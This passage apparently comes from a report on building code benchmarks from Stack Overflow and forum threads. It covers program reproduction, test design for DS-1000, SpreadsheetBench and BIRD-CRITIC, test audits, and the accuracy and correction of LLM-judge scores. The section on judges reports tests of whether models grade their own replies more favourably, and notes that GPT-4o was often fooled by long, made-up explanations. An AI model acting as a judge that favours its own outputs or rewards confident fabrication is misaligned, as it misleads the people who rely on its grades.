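The researchers drew a random sample of 203 of the 427 threads. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote candidate programs for them, OpenAI's GPT-4o reviewed the programs, and two people with experience in debugging research judged the results. The two judges often disagreed on the first 25 threads, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After discussing concrete examples and refining their guidelines, they agreed perfectly on the next batch.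 This suggests that the judges relied on the guidelines to decide many cases that the threads left open, so another pair of judges might have decided them differently. The published benchmark, ReprodgenBench-V, contains 176 human-validated pairs of faulty and fixed programs.

### What the open models achieved

The researchers then tested smaller open models on the 203 threads. The best was Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Coder, which took an average of 35 seconds per thread.

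| Qwen 2.5 Coder on 203 threads | Execution rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs | 60.00% | 58.12% |
| Fixed programs | 52.21% | 51.72% |

Faulty programs are easier to produce because the asker has often posted most of the code. Ayon and colleagues also found that the models often failed to infer the right library versions. Newer models would probably do better, since the tested models date from 2023 to 2025.

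The success rates are almost as high as the execution rates, but they depend on the verdicts of Qwen 3, a smaller Alibaba model. Its comments had also guided the revisions, so programs that reached the end had often already been changed to address them. The researchers compared its verdicts with human ones using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a judge accepts wrong programs or rejects right ones. Qwen 3 scored at least 0.89 on the written notes, 0.78 on faulty programs and only 0.50 on fixed ones. Gemma 3 scored only slightly higher on fixed programs, at 0.54. The 51.72% is therefore a weak estimate of how many fixes were right, and people would need to check a sample before anyone used such programs as reference answers.

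Finally, Ayon and colleagues tested whether Reprodgen could produce a fix without seeing the human solution. They ran Gemma 3 on 29 of the GitHub issues, and 90% of its fixed programs ran. They report a success rate of 8.3%, but also 11 correct fixes, which would be 38% of 29. With the human solution, Gemma 3 had a success rate of 46% on all 50 issues. A rate of 8.3% without it would therefore mean that the model depended almost entirely on that solution, while 38% would mean that it could often find a fix by itself.

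## Writing tests that accept any correct answer

Once the code from a thread runs, the builder needs a test that separates correct replies from wrong ones. The accepted answer is only one way to solve the problem, so a test modelled on it can fail a correct reply that differs from it, which makes the model look worse than it is. The test can also pass a wrong reply that happens to give the expected output, which makes the model look better than it is.

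Both errors are common even in programming contests, where the organisers write each problem with testing in mind. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) ran the tests in CodeContests, a collection of contest problems, on the solutions that the collection lists as correct. In 35 of 122 problems, some of these solutions failed. Some tests accepted only one output when the problem allowed several. Others used automatically altered inputs that broke the problem's rules, such as a zero where the description required a positive number.

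*Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) covers the opposite error. AI agents wrote extra tests for contest problems and found 589 faulty submissions across 74 problems that had passed the official tests. Of these, 545 gave a wrong answer and 44 crashed. One submission handled the first row of a table separately and forgot to update its running maximum there, a bug that most inputs would not reveal.

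Tests are harder to write for forum questions than for contest problems because askers describe a goal to other people and rarely list the outputs they would accept.

### An example with three replies

One Stack Overflow question in DS-1000 came from someone who wanted to find the columns of a pandas table whose names contain "spike" but are not exactly "spike". Lai and colleagues noticed that the answer with the most votes ignores the second condition:

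`[col for col in df.columns if 'spike' in col]`

They corrected it by adding the missing check:

`[col for col in df.columns if 'spike' in col and col != 'spike']`

Suppose a builder tests replies on a table with the columns "spiked-in", "price" and "spike-2", and requires exactly the same output as the corrected answer. Suppose a model applies both conditions but returns the column names in alphabetical order.

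| Reply | Output for the first table | Output after adding a column called "spike" | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected answer | spiked-in, spike-2 | spiked-in, spike-2 | Yes |
| Highest-voted answer | spiked-in, spike-2 | spiked-in, spike-2, spike | No |
| Alphabetical reply | spike-2, spiked-in | spike-2, spiked-in | Yes |

With only the first table, the exact comparison wrongly passes the highest-voted answer and wrongly fails the alphabetical one. The highest-voted answer fails on the second table. To accept the alphabetical answer, the builder can sort both lists before comparing them. Comparing them as sets would also ignore the order, but it would pass a reply that listed the same name twice.

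Ignoring the order is reasonable here because the asker wanted the names to look up columns. If they had asked for the names in the order they appear in the table, the alphabetical reply would be wrong. No general rule settles which differences matter, so the builder has to work that out from each question. Lai and colleagues strengthened their test to catch the missing condition, but it still compares the lists exactly and could fail a reply that reorders the names.

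### How DS-1000 tests its problems

Lai and colleagues started with Stack Overflow questions that had at least one vote, 1,000 views and an accepted answer. They ranked these by votes and views, adjusted for age, and drew a random pool of 4,500. Annotators scored each question on whether it included example inputs and outputs, seemed difficult for a model, was useful in practice, had a clear description, and could feasibly be tested. They kept 451 questions, from which the benchmark's 1,000 problems were made.

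Each problem is a question followed by code with a gap, which the model fills, typically with a few lines. The code before the gap loads the libraries and defines the data, and the code after it usually prints a variable with a fixed name, such as `result`. The fixed name lets the test find the answer, which removes one reason a correct reply might fail.

The annotators turned the asker's example into a test case and wrote more by hand, for an average of 1.6 per problem. Some calculations give slightly different decimals depending on the order of the steps, so those tests allow a small difference from the reference output. For charts, a reply passes if its image is identical to the reference image. Otherwise, the test checks the chart for the features named in the question, such as blue dashed grid lines, and ignores choices that the question left open.

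Random output needs a different kind of check. One asker wanted random numbers from a log-uniform distribution, in which the logarithms of the numbers are spread evenly. Two correct programs will produce different numbers, so the test draws 10,000 from each program and uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

D = max over x of | F(x) − G(x) |

F(x) is the share of the reply's numbers that are at most x, and G(x) is the same share for the reference. The reply passes if it returns the right quantity of numbers and D is at most 0.1. The closest function the asker had found was NumPy's ordinary uniform generator. Between 1 and e, the range in the test, the largest gap between its distribution and the log-uniform one is about 0.12, so the test should catch a reply that uses it. Two correct samples of this size would usually differ by less than 0.02, so the limit is loose enough that a reply with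 a smaller mistake could pass.

### Limits on the code a reply may use

For 19.4% of the problems, Lai and colleagues also restricted how the code could be written. A loop can give the right output but be too slow for the asker, like the word count that Reprodgen had to reproduce. The test for the log-uniform question therefore rejects any reply that contains a "for" or "while" loop.

Another question concerned sparse matrices, which save memory by storing only some values. The asker had set the diagonal to zero and wanted to remove the zeros that the matrix still stored, without converting it to a full matrix and back. An ordinary comparison treats a stored zero and a missing value as equal, so the test also counts the stored values. It bans the functions that would do the conversion.

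These limits catch replies that technically work but ignore the request. They can also reject good replies that use a short loop for something harmless, such as checking inputs. Timing the code is a more direct test but takes more work.

### How often the DS-1000 tests are wrong

Before release, the annotators required each test to reject programs they knew to be wrong, including solutions to altered versions of the same problem.

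To measure the errors that remained, they chose ten problems from each of the seven libraries and had Codex-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, write 40 programs for each problem, 2,800 in all. They then compared the test results with their own judgments. Of the programs that passed, 1.8% were wrong, and of those that failed, 0.5% were right.

From these rates we can estimate how much the errors affect a score. If S is the share of programs that pass, d the share of passes that are wrong and o the share of failures that are right, the true share of correct programs is

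S × (1 − d) + (1 − S) × o

Correcting for grading errors would lower Codex-002's score only from 43.3% to about 42.8%. The error rates could differ for other models, which may write different kinds of programs.

The errors also came from only a few of the 70 problems. Four had at least one wrong program that passed, and four had at least one right program that failed. Lai and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that the tests for 60% of problems in APPS, a collection of contest and interview questions, accepted a wrong program, although APPS has 13.2 test cases per problem. They warn that the figures are not directly comparable, because the models and methods differed. Still, a few well-chosen inputs can be better than many similar ones.

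*DSCodeBench* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark made from code on GitHub, criticises DS-1000 for vague questions, inconsistent formats and too little variety in its test inputs.

### Where models stand on these questions now

DS-1000 scores are mostly of historical interest. The benchmark's official table, DS1000, ends with models from 2024, led by OpenAI's GPT-4o at 59.9%. Wizwand's *Code Generation on DS-1000*, a page that collects published results, lists a higher score of 69.9% from June 2025 for the EG-CFG method running on DeepSeek-V3.

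Some low scores in the official table also seem to come from the format. DeepSeek's Coder V2 scored 46.7% in its base version, which continues text, but only 23.3% in the version trained to follow instructions. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 21.6%, below many much smaller models. These models were probably better at pandas than their scores suggest, and failed tests because they often repeated the surrounding code or added explanations instead of just filling the gap.

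The benchmark also runs on old software, including pandas 1.3.5, so a correct reply that uses a newer function can fail.

*DSEffi-Bench* (Gong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence, using Stack Overflow questions from 2021 to 2025 about making data science code faster. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed irrelevant posts, rewrote the rest as problems and wrote the tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then removed poor results, and two experienced programmers worked through 1,247 of the remaining candidates until they had 1,000 good ones.

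Both programmers wrote their own solution to each problem after reading the accepted answer, and the better solution, or a mixture of the two, became the reference answer. Of the reference answers, 17.5% closely follow the accepted answer, 32.2% refine it, and 50.3% use a fundamentally different strategy. A test that required the accepted method would therefore have failed many of the programmers' own solutions.

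Each problem has about 39 test cases, of which 12 use large inputs, and a reply fails if it takes more than five seconds on any of them. GPT-5.4 solved 66.9% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 61.3%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. The scores can't be compared with those on DS-1000, because a correct but slow program can fail these tests. GPT-5.4 may have had a small advantage, because it was used to help decide which problems were clear enough to keep.

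Gong and colleagues also replaced bans on loops with a speed score. They timed every correct solution to a problem and placed each one between the slowest and the fastest:

speed score = (log t_slowest − log t_reply) / (log t_slowest − log t_fastest)

If the fastest program takes 0.01 seconds, the slowest 1 second and the reply 0.1 seconds, the reply scores 0.5. The human reference solutions averaged 86.6%. The best model, Kimi K2.5, solved only 40.2% of the problems and averaged 73.6% on those. A test that checks only the output would not detect this difference in speed.

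### Several spreadsheets for each Excel question

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SpreadsheetBench*, built a benchmark from four Excel forums and blogs: ExcelForum, Chandoo, MrExcel and ExcelGuru. They selected posts using four criteria:

- The question had a solution. Some posts carry a "solved" tag. For the others, GPT-4 looked for signs such as a thank-you note at the end.
- It was only about manipulating a spreadsheet. Keyword searches and annotators removed questions about features of Excel itself, such as buttons and forms.
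- It was feasible to test. Annotators dropped posts that had no spreadsheet attached, were ambiguous or had too many replies.
- It was representative. The researchers preferred posts with many views, and annotators kept a mixture of easy and hard ones.

In these forums, askers often spread the details of a problem over several replies. GPT-4 condensed each discussion into one instruction. Annotators checked it and added the cells where the answer should go, such as D2:D6, because a correct result in another column would otherwise fail. The model usually replies with Python code that changes the file, but the test checks only the resulting cells, so the model can use any method.

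Ma and colleagues observed that forum users often offer a fix that works on the posted spreadsheet but fails when the data changes slightly. For example, a formula might assume that every cell contains a number and break on a blank one. For most questions, annotators therefore made two more versions of the spreadsheet with altered data, focusing on awkward cases such as empty cells that should contain zeros. The benchmark has 912 instructions and 2,729 test cases, about three per instruction.

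The annotators produced the reference answers by applying the forum's solution to each altered spreadsheet. If that solution worked only on the original, the reference answer would be wrong, and models that handled the blank cells properly would fail the test. Two rounds of checks should have caught many such cases, but Ma and colleagues do not report how many.

They calculated an average pass rate, which they call the soft score, and a strict score, which they call the hard score. GPT-4o, the best model they tested on the full benchmark, had a soft score of 18.35% and a hard score of 15.02%. A test that used one randomly chosen spreadsheet per question would on average give the soft score, so it would have overstated the share of fully working solutions by about a fifth.

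Four Excel experts, tested on 50 of the instructions, reached a soft score of 71.33% and a hard score of 62%. They could have made mistakes on more than a third of the questions, since they did all the work within a day. Unclear instructions and faulty reference answers may also explain part of the gap between their scores and 100%.

A later revision suggests that the tests needed repair. In December 2025 Shortcut, a company that makes a spreadsheet agent, worked with the original researchers to release a subset of 400 tasks that people had validated for automatic grading. Shortcut's *SpreadsheetBench Verified* (2025) reports that the best score on SpreadsheetBench had risen from 20% to 68.9% in a year. Two months before the release, a leaderboard in Shortcut (2025) had ranked the company's own agent first at 59.25%, ahead of Microsoft's Copilot in Excel at 57.2%.

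Scores on the smaller set are higher still. GPT for Work's *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%* counts 370 of the 400 tasks as correct, 19 as "debatable" and 11 as wrong. If all the debatable replies were right, the score would be 97.25%. The company, which makes GPT for Excel, has an interest in calling its failures debatable, but at this level even a few doubtful tests can affect the ranking of products. SpreadsheetBench's website now also shows a much longer kind of task, completing a company's financial model across several sheets.

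### Moving SQL problems onto new databases

BIRD-CRITIC tests whether models can repair faulty SQL, the language that programs use to query and change databases. In *SWE-SQL*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind InfiBench, built the tasks from faulty SQL on Stack Overflow. One set has 530 tasks for the database system PostgreSQL. A second has 570 tasks across four systems whose versions of SQL differ, with 276 for PostgreSQL and 98 each for MySQL, SQL Server and Oracle.

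The researchers required posts to meet at least three of four criteria: having runnable SQL with an identifiable fault, involving an important database concept, being reasonably complex, and giving enough context. Ten trained annotators then rebuilt each problem as follows.

1. They identified what the asker wanted and why the SQL failed.
2. They chose a suitable database from an older benchmark, BIRD-SQL, whose databases cover subjects such as California schools and superheroes. The researchers had already changed some table and column names.
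3. They adapted the asker's SQL to the new database and ran it to confirm that the same error appeared.
4. They wrote a new solution, and a set of test cases in Python and SQL.
5. They exchanged tasks, added further test cases and deliberately put errors into the SQL to make sure the tests caught them. Three senior experts settled any disagreements.

The annotators wrote a new solution for each task, so the accepted answer no longer determines what counts as correct. The new database also supplies the data missing from the post.

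### Why comparing results fails when a task changes the database

Builders usually test a SQL query by running it and the reference query on the same database and comparing the rows they return. This works well for a question such as "which schools have more than 500 pupils?" if the test ignores row order, unless the question asks for a particular order. BIRD-CRITIC uses this method for ordinary queries.

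Commands that insert, update or delete data often return no rows. Suppose a table lists some schools twice, and the asker wants to keep one row for each. A correct command deletes the extra rows and returns nothing. Commands that delete every row or no rows also return nothing, so a test that compares only the returned rows would pass all three.

The builder could instead compare the resulting tables, but this might fail a correct reply. If the asker did not say which copy to keep, one solution may keep the older row and another the newer one. Both solutions leave every school listed once, but their tables differ.

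A better test checks the asker's requirements after the command has run. In this example, it would check that no school still appears twice and that every school originally in the table is still there. The first check catches the command that deletes nothing, and the second catches the one that deletes everything. Li and colleagues had experts write such checks by hand for tasks that change data or the structure of a database. Their PostgreSQL set also includes 643 commands that prepare the database and 287 that clean up afterwards. Without such steps, one reply could change the data that the next one is tested on.

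A third group of tasks restricts the SQL itself, for example by requiring or forbidding a certain feature. These restrictions resemble the limits on code in DS-1000 and carry the same risk.

### What the BIRD-CRITIC scores mean

Li and colleagues report annotator agreement of 94.53% on the PostgreSQL tasks and 92.98% on the mixed set. Even agreement this high does not rule out errors, because annotators can agree on a wrong answer. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, a later audit of the older benchmarks on ddkang's blog, reports errors in 52.8% of a smaller BIRD set and 62.8% of Spider 2.0-Snow. These rates do not apply to BIRD-CRITIC, which has its own questions and solutions, but they show how difficult SQL annotation is.

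A reply solves a task only if it passes every test case. OpenAI's o3-mini did best on the PostgreSQL tasks, solving 38.87%, and tied with o1-preview on the mixed set at 33.33%. On the PostgreSQL set, it solved 57.95% of the tasks that manage data but only 32.30% of the ordinary queries. Li and colleagues think ordinary queries are harder because they vary so much in logic and purpose.

The tests may also contribute to the failures. The researchers examined 100 failed tasks and found that 26.9% of the failures involved mismatched output, such as an extra column. An asker might not mind an extra column, but a comparison of results would reject it. The hand-written checks for data changes could allow more variation.

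The leaderboard on BIRD's website is out of date. An o1-preview entry from April 2025 leads the "Open" version of the benchmark with 35.5%, which is weak evidence of what the latest models could do with the same tasks.

### Checking tests after release

Researchers have begun to audit published benchmarks and often find weak tests. For *CodeAssay* (2026), reviewers judged the tests inadequate in 111 of 138 coding tasks. In seven cases, the reference answer failed or contradicted its own tests. The reviewers kept 135 of the tasks and strengthened their tests, raising the number of checks from 814 to 1,242, or from about six per task to about nine.

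They also used mutation analysis, a systematic version of what the BIRD-CRITIC annotators did by hand. A program adds small faults to a correct solution, for example by turning "greater than" into "less than", and counts how many of the faulty versions the tests reject. This count is more informative than coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, because a test can run a line without checking whether its result is right.

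Mutation analysis finds tests that pass wrong replies, but not tests that fail correct ones. To find those, reviewers need correct solutions that differ from the reference. *SciCode-Verified* (2026) describes repairs to a benchmark of scientific programming problems that had understated models' abilities. The benchmark's faults included wrong reference answers, overly strict rounding limits, tests that depended on particular random numbers, and conventions the question never mentioned. In five subproblems, the reference values changed only because the same code gave different results with modern software.

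Auditors of a test suite can make the same mistakes as its builders. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, the agents' findings depended on eight reference solutions to each problem. On one problem, a comparison with 200 submissions showed that the references were the outliers, and the researchers withdrew all 123 findings.

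## Grading answers that cannot be run

When a thread asks for an explanation or advice, there is usually no code to test. Benchmark builders can check the reply for certain words, give an LLM judge the reply and the accepted answer, or write a rubric that lists the points a good reply should make and what each is worth.

### Keyword rules in InfiBench

Li and colleagues, who built InfiBench, avoided LLM judges because they considered them costly and possibly biased. For each question, their experts chose one or more of four checks and wrote the details by hand:

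- Keyword matching, used for 57% of questions, looks for words or patterns. One question concerns the limits of a debugging function in the web framework Laravel. A reply earns half a point for "override" and half for "dumper" or "dump".
- Blank filling (12%) makes the model complete a sentence such as "Use [blank] instead of [blank]", and checks what it puts in each blank.
- Unit testing (19%) runs the code in the reply.
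- Dialogue similarity (12%) measures how many words the reply shares with a shortened human answer. The expert decides how much overlap earns credit. In one question, a similarity of 0.30 earns nothing, 0.51 earns the full point, and values in between earn a proportional share.

Each question is worth one point, which the expert can divide unevenly. If four keywords have weights of 2, 1, 1 and 1, the first earns 0.4 points and the others 0.2 each. Li and colleagues let a model answer each question ten times and counted only its best reply, so InfiBench scores are higher than a programmer who asks once should expect.

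Rules like these can miss a good answer that uses different words. Li and colleagues graded the original Stack Overflow answers with their own rules, and the accepted answers scored only 52.90%. Much of the loss comes from the format. Accepted answers scored 6% on unit tests, presumably because the responders could not know which function names the tests would call. But they also scored only 67.58% on keyword questions, although each had satisfied its asker. Part of the reason may be that the experts had reworded the questions.

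Li and colleagues also compared the rules with GPT-4o as a judge. For each of 100 questions, a human expert compared two model replies and decided whether one was better, both were right or both were wrong. Where the rules and the expert each ranked one reply higher, their rankings matched in 40 of 47 cases (85.1%). The rankings from GPT-4o and the expert matched in 35 of 45 such cases (77.8%). The samples are small, and the experts had written the rules themselves, which probably raised the rules' agreement with them.

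The expert considered both replies good in 34 pairs, and the rules agreed in only 10 of them, compared with 15 for GPT-4o. The expert considered both replies bad in 12 pairs, and the rules agreed in 6 of them, compared with none for GPT-4o. The rules were too strict and GPT-4o was too generous. Li and colleagues found that long, made-up explanations often fooled GPT-4o. *VisCodex* (2025), a later paper on models that read images, uses keyword rules and unit tests where they fit, and has GPT-4o compare the reply with the accepted answer when a question depends mostly on explanation.

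### How StackEval tested its judge

Shah and colleagues measured how often LLM judges like StackEval's agree with people. For each of 136 StackEval questions, they had one of four models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, write an answer. Human experts graded each reply against the accepted answer on the 0-to-3 scale below, and another expert then checked the grades.

| Score | Meaning | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
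| 3 | Accurate and detailed, with guidance that improves the asker's understanding | Yes |
| 2 | Accurate on the main points, so the asker can proceed without more help | Yes |
| 1 | Partly right, but the asker has to keep searching | No |
| 0 | Wrong, irrelevant or misleading | No |

A judge counted as agreeing with the experts if both scored a reply 1 or lower, or both scored it 2 or higher, so giving a 3 where the experts gave a 2 was not an error. Each judge graded the replies in four set-ups, and the researchers averaged ten runs of each.

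| Judge | Question and reply only | With step-by-step reasoning | With the accepted answer | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78.3% | 73.9% | 83.6% | 84.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.3% | 81.7% | 82.1% | 82.8% |
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 80.7% | 77.6% | 81.9% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.7% | 76.1% | 80.3% | 81.2% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 79.9% | 80.1% | 81.1% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71.3% | 66.6% | 72.9% | 74.9% |

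Seeing the accepted answer helped all six judges. Step-by-step reasoning without it made four of them worse, and Shah and colleagues suggest that a judge with nothing to compare against may overthink. At its best, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the experts on 84.4% of the 136 replies, or about 115, up from about 106 when it saw only the question and the reply. Most of that gain came from the accepted answer.

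Shah and colleagues give a margin of 1.8 percentage points for the 84.4%, which reflects only the variation between runs. With 136 replies, the true rate could plausibly be between 78% and 90%, so the experiment is too small to rank the better judges. An appendix lists GPT-4 Turbo at 86.2% in what appears to be the same set-up. The appendix also shows that a model can be better at answering than at judging. OpenAI's o1-preview led StackEval but agreed with the experts on only 80.9% of replies.

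Shah and colleagues do not report how many of the 136 replies the experts accepted. If the experts accepted 70%, a judge that accepted everything would agree with them 70% of the time. Shah and colleagues also do not say whether the judges more often passed bad replies or failed good ones, which matters a great deal for the final scores.

The judge's instructions require code to "work without user editing", but the judge cannot run the code and has to decide by reading it. This is a reason to use test cases for code whenever possible.

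### Whether judges favour their own replies

A judge might give higher grades to its own replies. To test this, Shah and colleagues had the six models in the table answer questions and grade one another. They compared the grades each model gave its own replies with the average grades the other models gave those replies. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which produces a p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large in the model's favour if it had no preference for its own replies.

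Without the accepted answer, two models had p-values just below the usual threshold of 0.05: Llama 3.1 70B (0.048) and Mistral Large 2 (0.039). With the accepted answer and step-by-step reasoning, the p-values ranged from 0.156 to 0.326. Shah and colleagues suggest that a reference answer may eliminate the bias.

The p-values cannot show that the models have no preference for their own answers. A value above 0.05 means that the test did not detect a preference, perhaps because there was none or perhaps because it was too small to find. The researchers do not report how large the differences were. The p-values also hint at a small bias. The test checks only for differences in the model's own favour, so without any bias about half of the p-values should be above 0.5, yet all twelve are below 0.33. They are not independent, because they come from the same models grading one another, but a slight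 preference would explain them better than none.

The two results below 0.05 are weak on their own. A common correction for running six tests lowers the threshold to about 0.008, and neither result is close to that. The experiment also leaves open whether a judge favours other models from the same company, which would matter if GPT-4 Turbo graded a newer OpenAI model. A builder can reduce this risk by using judges from several companies.

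### What newer studies of judges found

*From Code to Courtroom* (2025) notes that tests of judges in software engineering often use only a few hundred graded examples, and that there is little evidence on the judges' biases. More recent tests on programming answers show fairly good agreement with people. In *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026), a judge compared replies with an expert's answer and scored them from 0 to 5. Its weighted Cohen's kappa with human graders, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.655.

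*DeepRepoQA* (2026) tested answers to questions about whole code projects. A panel of three LLM judges and a panel of three human experts agreed on 88.2% of comparisons between pairs of systems. That figure is hard to compare with StackEval's 84.4%, because deciding which system is better is a different task from deciding whether one reply is acceptable, and because a panel can even out its members' mistakes.

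He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, question how such studies compare judges with people. Researchers often measure how closely the judge matches the combined grade of several people, and how closely those people match one another. This favours the judge, because a combined grade is steadier than one person's. He, Shan and colleagues instead compared each person's grade with the combined grade of the others.

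They applied this to summaries of code, descriptions of code changes, and ratings of readability. People reached an agreement of 0.84 on how well summaries of Java code covered their content, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.58. Three much newer models did no better overall, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.59, GPT-5.5 at 0.52 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.49. The researchers reused prompts from the older studies, which may have held the newer models back, and their tasks involve more taste than deciding whether an answer solves a problem. Still, a stronger model may not be a better judge, so a builder would need to test it.

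As a judge, GPT-4 Turbo appeared to beat people on summaries that the human graders disagreed about. When the researchers put a person in its place, that person seemed to have a similar advantage, so the apparent lead can come from selecting summaries on which the other graders disagreed.

### Rubrics written by hand

Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues (2026) put far more work into each question in *RubberDuckBench*. They took 15 questions, five each in Java, Python and C++, from programmers' comments on proposed code changes on GitHub. Each question concerns a particular line in a real project, so it needs more context than a typical forum question.

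One asks whether it matters that a C++ program looks up a value with a function called `at` instead of square brackets. The rubric gives seven points, and a reply starts with all of them and loses points for errors:

- Two points depend on recognising that the methods differ. A reply loses one point if it does not say either way and two if it says there is no difference.
- Three depend on what happens when the program looks up a missing entry. The reply should explain the difference and notice that this program never does so.
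- Two depend on explaining that square brackets cannot be used here, because the surrounding function promises not to change the data.

Mohammed and colleagues penalise false statements more heavily than omissions. They also accept different wordings of the same point, such as saying that the methods differ if an entry is missing or that they do not differ if it is present.

Before writing the rubrics, the researchers wrote small programs that demonstrate the right answers. They revised each rubric after trying it on a sample of model replies. This took about 12 person-hours per rubric, or 180 hours for the benchmark. At that rate, rubrics for StackEval's 925 questions would take about 11,100 hours, more than five years of full-time work for one person.

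Three of the researchers graded every reply independently, and their grades were very consistent, with a reliability of 0.991 on a scale where 1 is perfect. An LLM judge reached 0.709, with errors of over 20% in some cases. The human figure may overstate reliability, since the graders had probably helped to write the rubrics.

Rubrics also give partial credit, which can make replies look more useful than they are. Of the 20 models tested, xAI's Grok 4 scored highest, at 69.29%, but it gave a fully correct reply to only 3 of the 15 questions, even when the researchers counted the best of three attempts. On average, models included false information in their replies to 58.3% of the questions. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

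A cheaper option is to have an LLM judge apply the rubric. In *Code-QA-Bench* (2026), the judge scores accuracy, completeness and specificity from 0 to 5 and averages the three scores. Specificity did little to distinguish models when they could read the project's code, because they all scored at least 4.78.

### What an 84% accurate judge does to a score

Suppose a builder uses a judge that is right 84% of the time, like GPT-4 Turbo with the accepted answer and step-by-step reasoning. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how its mistakes affect the measured acceptance rate, p. Let θ be the true share of acceptable replies, q₁ the chance that the judge accepts a good reply, and q₀ the chance that it rejects a bad one. Then, on average,

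p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

The first part counts good replies that the judge accepts, and the second counts bad ones that it lets through.

Shah and colleagues do not report q₁ and q₀, so we must assume values. An even-handed judge would grade 84% of both good and bad replies correctly. A lenient judge might accept 96% of good replies but reject only 66% of bad ones. It would also be 84% accurate if 60% of the replies in the test were good, since 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.66 = 0.84.

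| True acceptance rate | Measured by the even-handed judge | Measured by the lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| 70% | 63.6% | 77.4% |
| 90% | 77.2% | 89.8% |

The lenient judge is more realistic than the even-handed one. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that judges are often better at recognising correct answers than incorrect ones, and GPT-4o showed the same weakness on InfiBench. The even-handed judge would also reject 16% of a perfect model's replies, so no model should score much above 84%, yet o1-preview scored 95.5% on StackEval. If a judge with 84% accuracy produced that score, it must have accepted nearly all good replies. StackEval may therefore be fairly accurate for the best models and too generous to weak ones.

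Both judges also shrink the gap between two models, multiplying it by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0.68 for the even-handed judge and 0.62 for the lenient one. If one model's answers are truly acceptable 83% of the time and another's 80%, the lenient judge would on average show a gap of 1.9 points instead of 3. With 925 questions, chance can move each score by about two points in either direction, so the gap could easily vanish.

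This assumes that the judge errs at the same rates with both models. Suppose instead that it accepts 34% of the better model's bad replies but 50% of the weaker model's, perhaps because the weaker model writes longer and more confident explanations. The better model would then score 85.5% and the weaker one 86.8%, so the ranking would be wrong.

Builders can correct a score by rearranging the formula:

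θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the lenient judge, the correction turns a measured 77.4% back into the true 70%. The builder needs human grades to estimate q₀ and q₁, and these estimates add uncertainty. In one example, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 human-graded replies to narrow the likely range of the true score to ten points, even with unlimited test questions. StackEval's 136 would be too few to tell whether a three-point gap is real.

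A builder who compares models also needs human grades for replies from each one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on biology questions, where the judges were much worse at grading Gemma's replies. Correcting both scores with the same error rates could lead to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better. Fiedler recommends checking the judge separately on each model and being cautious about near ties.

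### When the accepted answer is wrong or not the only good one

These corrections treat human grades as correct, but StackEval's experts graded replies by comparing them with accepted answers, some of which may be wrong, out of date, or correct but not the best. In a test described in *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026), people read short questions with two answers each and chose the better answer from the text alone. They chose the one Stack Overflow had marked as best 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The other answer may often have been acceptable too.

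Judges differ in how closely they follow a wrong reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told judges to grade by the reference. On science questions with randomly swapped answers, GPT-4o followed this instruction 49.8% of the time, down from 98.5% with the original references. It often relied on its own knowledge and rejected replies that matched the wrong reference. GPT-5's rate fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

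In a forum benchmark, a judge that sometimes ignores the accepted answer may pass a correct reply when that answer is wrong, but it may also ignore a correct answer about software released after its training. A judge that always follows the accepted answer will fail correct replies whenever that answer is wrong. The researchers tested short factual answers, so judges may behave differently with long explanations of code. But if newer judges do follow references more closely, errors in accepted answers will affect scores more.

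The instructions also determine how a judge treats a different but valid solution. In *SWE-QA* (2025), the judge must lower the score for "any deviation, omission, or inaccuracy" compared with the reference. That could work for a question about what a function returns, but it is unfair when someone asks which of several good libraries to use. Shah and colleagues' instructions suit forum questions better, because the judge checks whether the reply would let the asker proceed and allows it to leave out minor details. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a review of research on judges, describes another solution, in which the judge is told to sort facts into critical, supporting and trivial ones so that it does not penalize small omissions. This improved agreement with people by an average of 6%.

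Builders can also improve the reference. InfiBench's experts consulted several highly voted answers when they wrote their rules, and Mohammed and colleagues checked theirs by running code. If neither is practical, a builder can at least read the replies that the judge rejected, starting with questions where several strong models gave the same answer and the judge marked it wrong. Stack Overflow recommends that people keep spot-checking judges' grades. Those checks should include some accepted replies, since most of a lenient judge's mistakes are wrong replies that it accepted.

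## What human responders had, and what the model is given

When a model gives a worse answer than a Stack Overflow responder, it may know less, or it may have had less to work with. Test builders usually give the model the text of a question and accept one reply. Forum responders worked under much looser conditions, so a fair comparison has to account for the differences.

### What a responder could use

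A person answering a forum question could draw on:

- the links, screenshots and files in the question
- the web, including documentation, bug reports and older threads
- their own computer, where they could run the asker's code and try out a fix
- comments, in which they could ask for a missing detail
- as much time as they liked, including the chance to correct an answer later
- the choice to skip the question

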